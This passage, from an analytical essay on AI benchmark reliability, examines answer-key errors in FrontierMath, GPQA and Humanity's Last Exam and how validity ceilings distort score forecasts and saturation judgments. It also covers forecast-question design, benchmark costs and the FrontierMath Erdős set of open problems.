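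Burnham's test of ten unsolved problems also becomes weaker. In the 25% row, about seven of the ten would have been broken, leaving 300 useful tries out of 1,000. If the other three problems each needed ten steps, with even odds of success at each step, GPT-5 had only about a 25% chance of solving any of them, so its failure is roughly what we should expect even if all three were within reach by Burnham's definition.

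### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

The top score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond limits its error rate to about 5%, or ten of the 198 questions, if the model matches broken items only by chance. That limit assumes that the model answers every sound question correctly. For a lower accuracy a, solving the score formula for e gives

e = (a − S) / (a − m).

If the model gets 2% of the sound questions wrong, the estimate falls to 2.3%, or about five questions.

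The assumption that a model matches wrong keys only by chance is weak, because a model that learned GPQA's public answers in training will match wrong keys as well as right ones. If m, the share of wrong keys the model matches, were 90%, the same score would be compatible with an error rate of 37%. m is much easier to estimate for FrontierMath, because its problems are private and its answers are long. For GPQA, a better estimate would require experts to answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the key, including questions that every model gets "right".

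Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions across many academic fields, and a project called HLE-Verified checked all of them. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. If every revision fixed a broken question, the error rate was between 46% and 73%, depending on how many of the uncertain questions were also broken.

Scores on HLE rose by only 7 to 10 points after the revisions. In FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, the audit changed a similar share of the problems and GPT-5.5's score rose by 33 points. Either the models still couldn't solve most of HLE's repaired questions, or many of the revisions fixed faults that hadn't lowered the models' scores. In the second case, the errors would have lowered HLE's ceiling by less than the share of questions revised.

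An audit can also end without a verdict, as it did for the 689 uncertain questions. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) presents in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels each reviewed benchmark "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information".

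## Reading scores and forecasts against the ceiling

Forecasters often project benchmark scores with an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, and flattens out as it nears a maximum. On the usual version, the logistic curve, a model's odds grow by the same factor every month. If S is the score and C is the ceiling, the odds are

S / (C − S).

A score of 52% is about halfway to a ceiling of 100%, with odds of 1.1 to 1, but close to a ceiling of 60%, with odds of 6.5 to 1.

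### Slow progress or a low ceiling

Suppose that the true ceiling is 60% and that the models' odds double every six months.

| Months | Score | Odds with a 60% ceiling | Odds with a 100% ceiling | Growth with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1 | 0.43 | |
| 6 | 40% | 2 | 0.67 | ×1.56 |
| 12 | 48% | 4 | 0.92 | ×1.38 |
| 18 | 53% | 8 | 1.14 | ×1.24 |
| 24 | 56% | 16 | 1.30 | ×1.14 |

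The models are improving at a constant rate, but their scores are rising more slowly because few sound items are left for them to get right. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would mistake this for a slowdown in progress.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report on where current trends lead, set the top of its curves at perfect performance. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in answer keys may make a perfect score impossible, but expects this to have little effect on the fit because most of the scores were below any such ceiling.

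The assumed ceiling affects a projection much more than it affects the fitted growth rate. FrontierMath's best score was about 2% in November 2024 and 29% in October 2025. A logistic curve through those two points has odds that grow by 31% a month if the ceiling is 100% and by 35% if it is 60%. By the end of April 2026, the curve with the 100% ceiling reaches 70%, while the curve with the 60% ceiling reaches only 52%.

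Two data points are too few for a serious forecast, but the 70% matches Epoch AI's own projection that FrontierMath scores would reach that level in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this believable in October 2025 because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, and solving those reliably would take them most of the way to 70%.

The projection's accuracy depends on the version of the dataset. On v1, GPT-5.5 scored about 52%, far below the projection. On the corrected v2, released 18 days before the period ended, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI. Although the projection was too high for v1, it was probably still too cautious about mathematical ability, because only 57% of the v1 problems were sound. A model that solved 70% of the sound problems would have scored about 40% on v1, well below GPT-5.5's score.

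The same assumption is built into a widely used summary of AI progress. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(A − D)))

Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A strong enough model approaches 100% on every benchmark. Multiplying the right-hand side by C would allow for a lower ceiling.

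If a benchmark's ceiling is 60%, assuming it is 100% understates the odds for a score of 52% by a factor of six. With the slope of 0.21 that Epoch AI reports for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, this error lowers the implied ability by 8.5 points, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The effect on the index itself should be much smaller, since it draws on many benchmarks and estimates each one's difficulty and slope from the same scores.

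### Writing a forecast question that survives a revision

Epoch AI first warned of widespread errors in FrontierMath seven weeks before the projection window ended. From then on, anyone betting on a score of 70% had to predict which version of the dataset the judge would use, and that choice mattered more than how good the models were.

The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* addresses two other risks. Its rules exclude pass@N scores and let the judge adjust or disqualify scores that contaminated training data has substantially raised.

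A question should also name the tester, the token limit, the tools and the exact dataset file. OpenAI tested its o3 and o3-mini models on a 180-problem set from November 2024, whereas Epoch AI used 290 private problems from February 2025. Epoch AI lists this as one possible reason why the two organisations' results differ.

The author then has to decide what happens if the publisher corrects the file. Keeping the old version keeps the question stable, but its undiscovered errors will still affect the score, and people may not test new models on it. Switching to the new version means the corrections can change the outcome.

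If the aim is to forecast ability, a better rule is to count only the problems that the revision leaves unchanged, because corrected answer keys can't affect the score on those. In FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, that would have been 172 of the original 300. This requires the publisher to release results for each problem, and the unchanged problems may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Better reliability or new solves

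A score can rise because models consistently solve problems they used to solve only occasionally, or because they solve problems no earlier model had solved. In the October 2025 article, Epoch AI proposed distinguishing between these causes once a model reached 70% on Tiers 1–3. Burnham would interpret the gain as better reliability if it came entirely from the 165 problems that some model had already solved, and as a meaningful advance in capability if much of it came from the other 125.

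Nobody appears to have published that split for Tiers 1–3, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results give a rough version for Tier 4. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that the model solved 15 of the 48 private problems, including four that no model had solved before. The runner-up, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 19%, or nine problems. Four of the six extra problems were therefore solved for the first time, and the other two reflect better reliability.

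With so few problems, chance could easily change that split. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of Epoch AI's two tests on Tier 4, but only four of them were the same.

On Tiers 1–3 of v1, the test would have favoured reliability almost regardless of how the models improved. Assuming the models matched the recorded answers on a quarter of the faulty problems, only about 32 of the 125 unsolved problems were sound. Solving all 32 would have added 11 points, but the score had to rise 41 points, from 29% to 70%.

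Corrections can also produce new solves even if no model has improved. If a model's answer was right but the answer key was wrong, fixing the key makes the problem look newly solved. A fair count would again include only unchanged problems.

### When to call a benchmark saturated

One rule is to call a benchmark saturated when the best score is close to the validity ceiling. By that rule, GPT-5.5 had nearly saturated FrontierMath v1, but nobody could have known this before the audit, when the benchmark seemed to have 48 points left.

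In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation without an audit by testing whether the top models are statistically tied. They divide the score gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. They found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

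They use "saturation" only for ties near the ceiling, and call ties at lower scores, which better models might break, "stagnation". But they estimate the ceiling from the highest score observed, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition. A cluster of models around 52% would get the same index whether the unsolved items were hard or broken.

On a small benchmark, the result also depends heavily on how we measure noise. Tier 4 v2 has only 41 private problems, so each is worth 2.4 points, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. If we treat the 41 problems as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

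Epoch AI reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the same problems, or 36 solved, while 量子位 reports 90.2%, or 37. Astra therefore leads by three or four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem Fable 5 did plus four more, two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in eight. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%, six problems behind Astra. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much between 3% and 7% of the time, depending on whether Sol solved the one problem Astra missed.

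Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating their results. With that adjustment, the gap between Astra and Sol gives an index of 0.44, which they would label moderate saturation. With the actual number of items, the index is 0.005, or very low saturation.

Epoch AI used a different rule in September 2026, when it declared Tier 4 saturated because every problem had been solved by at least one model. This also suggests that the ceiling of Tier 4 v2 is close to 100%. Like reach, the rule is useful only where models can't easily guess the answers. A single broken item whose listed answer no model ever matches would also keep a benchmark "unsaturated" indefinitely.

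A benchmark can stop ranking the best models long before it meets Epoch AI's rule. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that the top ten AI agents on SWE-bench Verified scored between 76% and 80% and were statistically tied. Together, they solved 91% of the tasks.

Weak grading caused part of the tie. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing solutions. After correcting for this, the group tied for first among the top 30 agents shrank from 23 to five, though neighbouring agents were still too close to separate.

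Pass-or-fail scoring can also hide real differences. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved. Its contest scores separate the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues rescored the same runs, giving credit only for matching the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one group, although nearly half of all runs had beaten the median contestant. More detailed scoring can therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer without new tasks, if the tasks measure something that can keep improving.

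The rule should depend on the purpose. Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the benchmark can separate them, even if many tasks remain unsolved. A forecaster needs the validity ceiling, because scores will level off there however capable the models are.

### Whether short-lived benchmarks are worth their cost

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and Epoch AI declared it saturated 14 months later. On an Epoch AI podcast, host Anson Ho presented Burnham with the pessimists' argument that researchers now spend millions of dollars on benchmarks that last a year or two, and that a benchmark that takes six months to build may be saturated by the time it is ready.

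Burnham replied that a saturated benchmark is not a problem in itself, because even one that models saturate on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. Burnham also thinks that careful work can delay saturation, and cites GPQA, which was released at the end of 2023 and in Burnham's view was not really saturated until late 2025. Burnham suggests limiting the risk of wasted work by releasing a few of the harder tasks early and dropping the project if models solve them.

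Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, argued on the same podcast that rising costs are acceptable as long as people care enough about the answers. His own project, MirrorCode, shows how hard it is to make a benchmark difficult enough. Models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, and they had saturated many of the early tasks before MirrorCode's release.

FrontierMath v2 supports both sides. Its top scores on the first day were so high that it had little room to measure further progress. But it showed that models were far better at these problems than v1 had suggested, which is the kind of information Burnham has in mind.

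Benchmark costs are likely to keep rising. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham calls the old recipe for reasoning benchmarks obsolete. That recipe combined text-only tasks, easy grading, a time scale of hours and problems that human experts could solve better than AI. Burnham recommends giving up at least one of these features, and accepts that the resulting benchmarks will take more time and money.

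### Unsolved problems as a benchmark

FrontierMath Erdős lacks the last of those features, since no human had solved its problems either. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that seemed especially difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem.

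Astra came close to a perfect score on Tier 4 but solved only two of these 68 problems, or 3%, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Four other models solved none. Difficult mathematics therefore still remained for models to solve after Tier 4 was saturated. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

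Within two months, by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 solutions don't count as a benchmark score because the rules allow each model only one attempt within the fixed budget.

The checker accepts any valid proof or disproof, so the benchmark has no answer key that could be wrong. A faulty translation of a problem into Lean could still make an item invalid. AI wrote 18 of the 68 translations, and Bloom reviewed them.

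The budget may limit scores more than translation errors do. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, on how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, with an 18-page written proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the Lean library lacked. A model could therefore find the right argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

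Future models may also learn the published solutions in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Excluding the 17 solved problems would leave 51 that were still unsolved at the end of October, so a score on them would not be comparable with Astra's original 3%.
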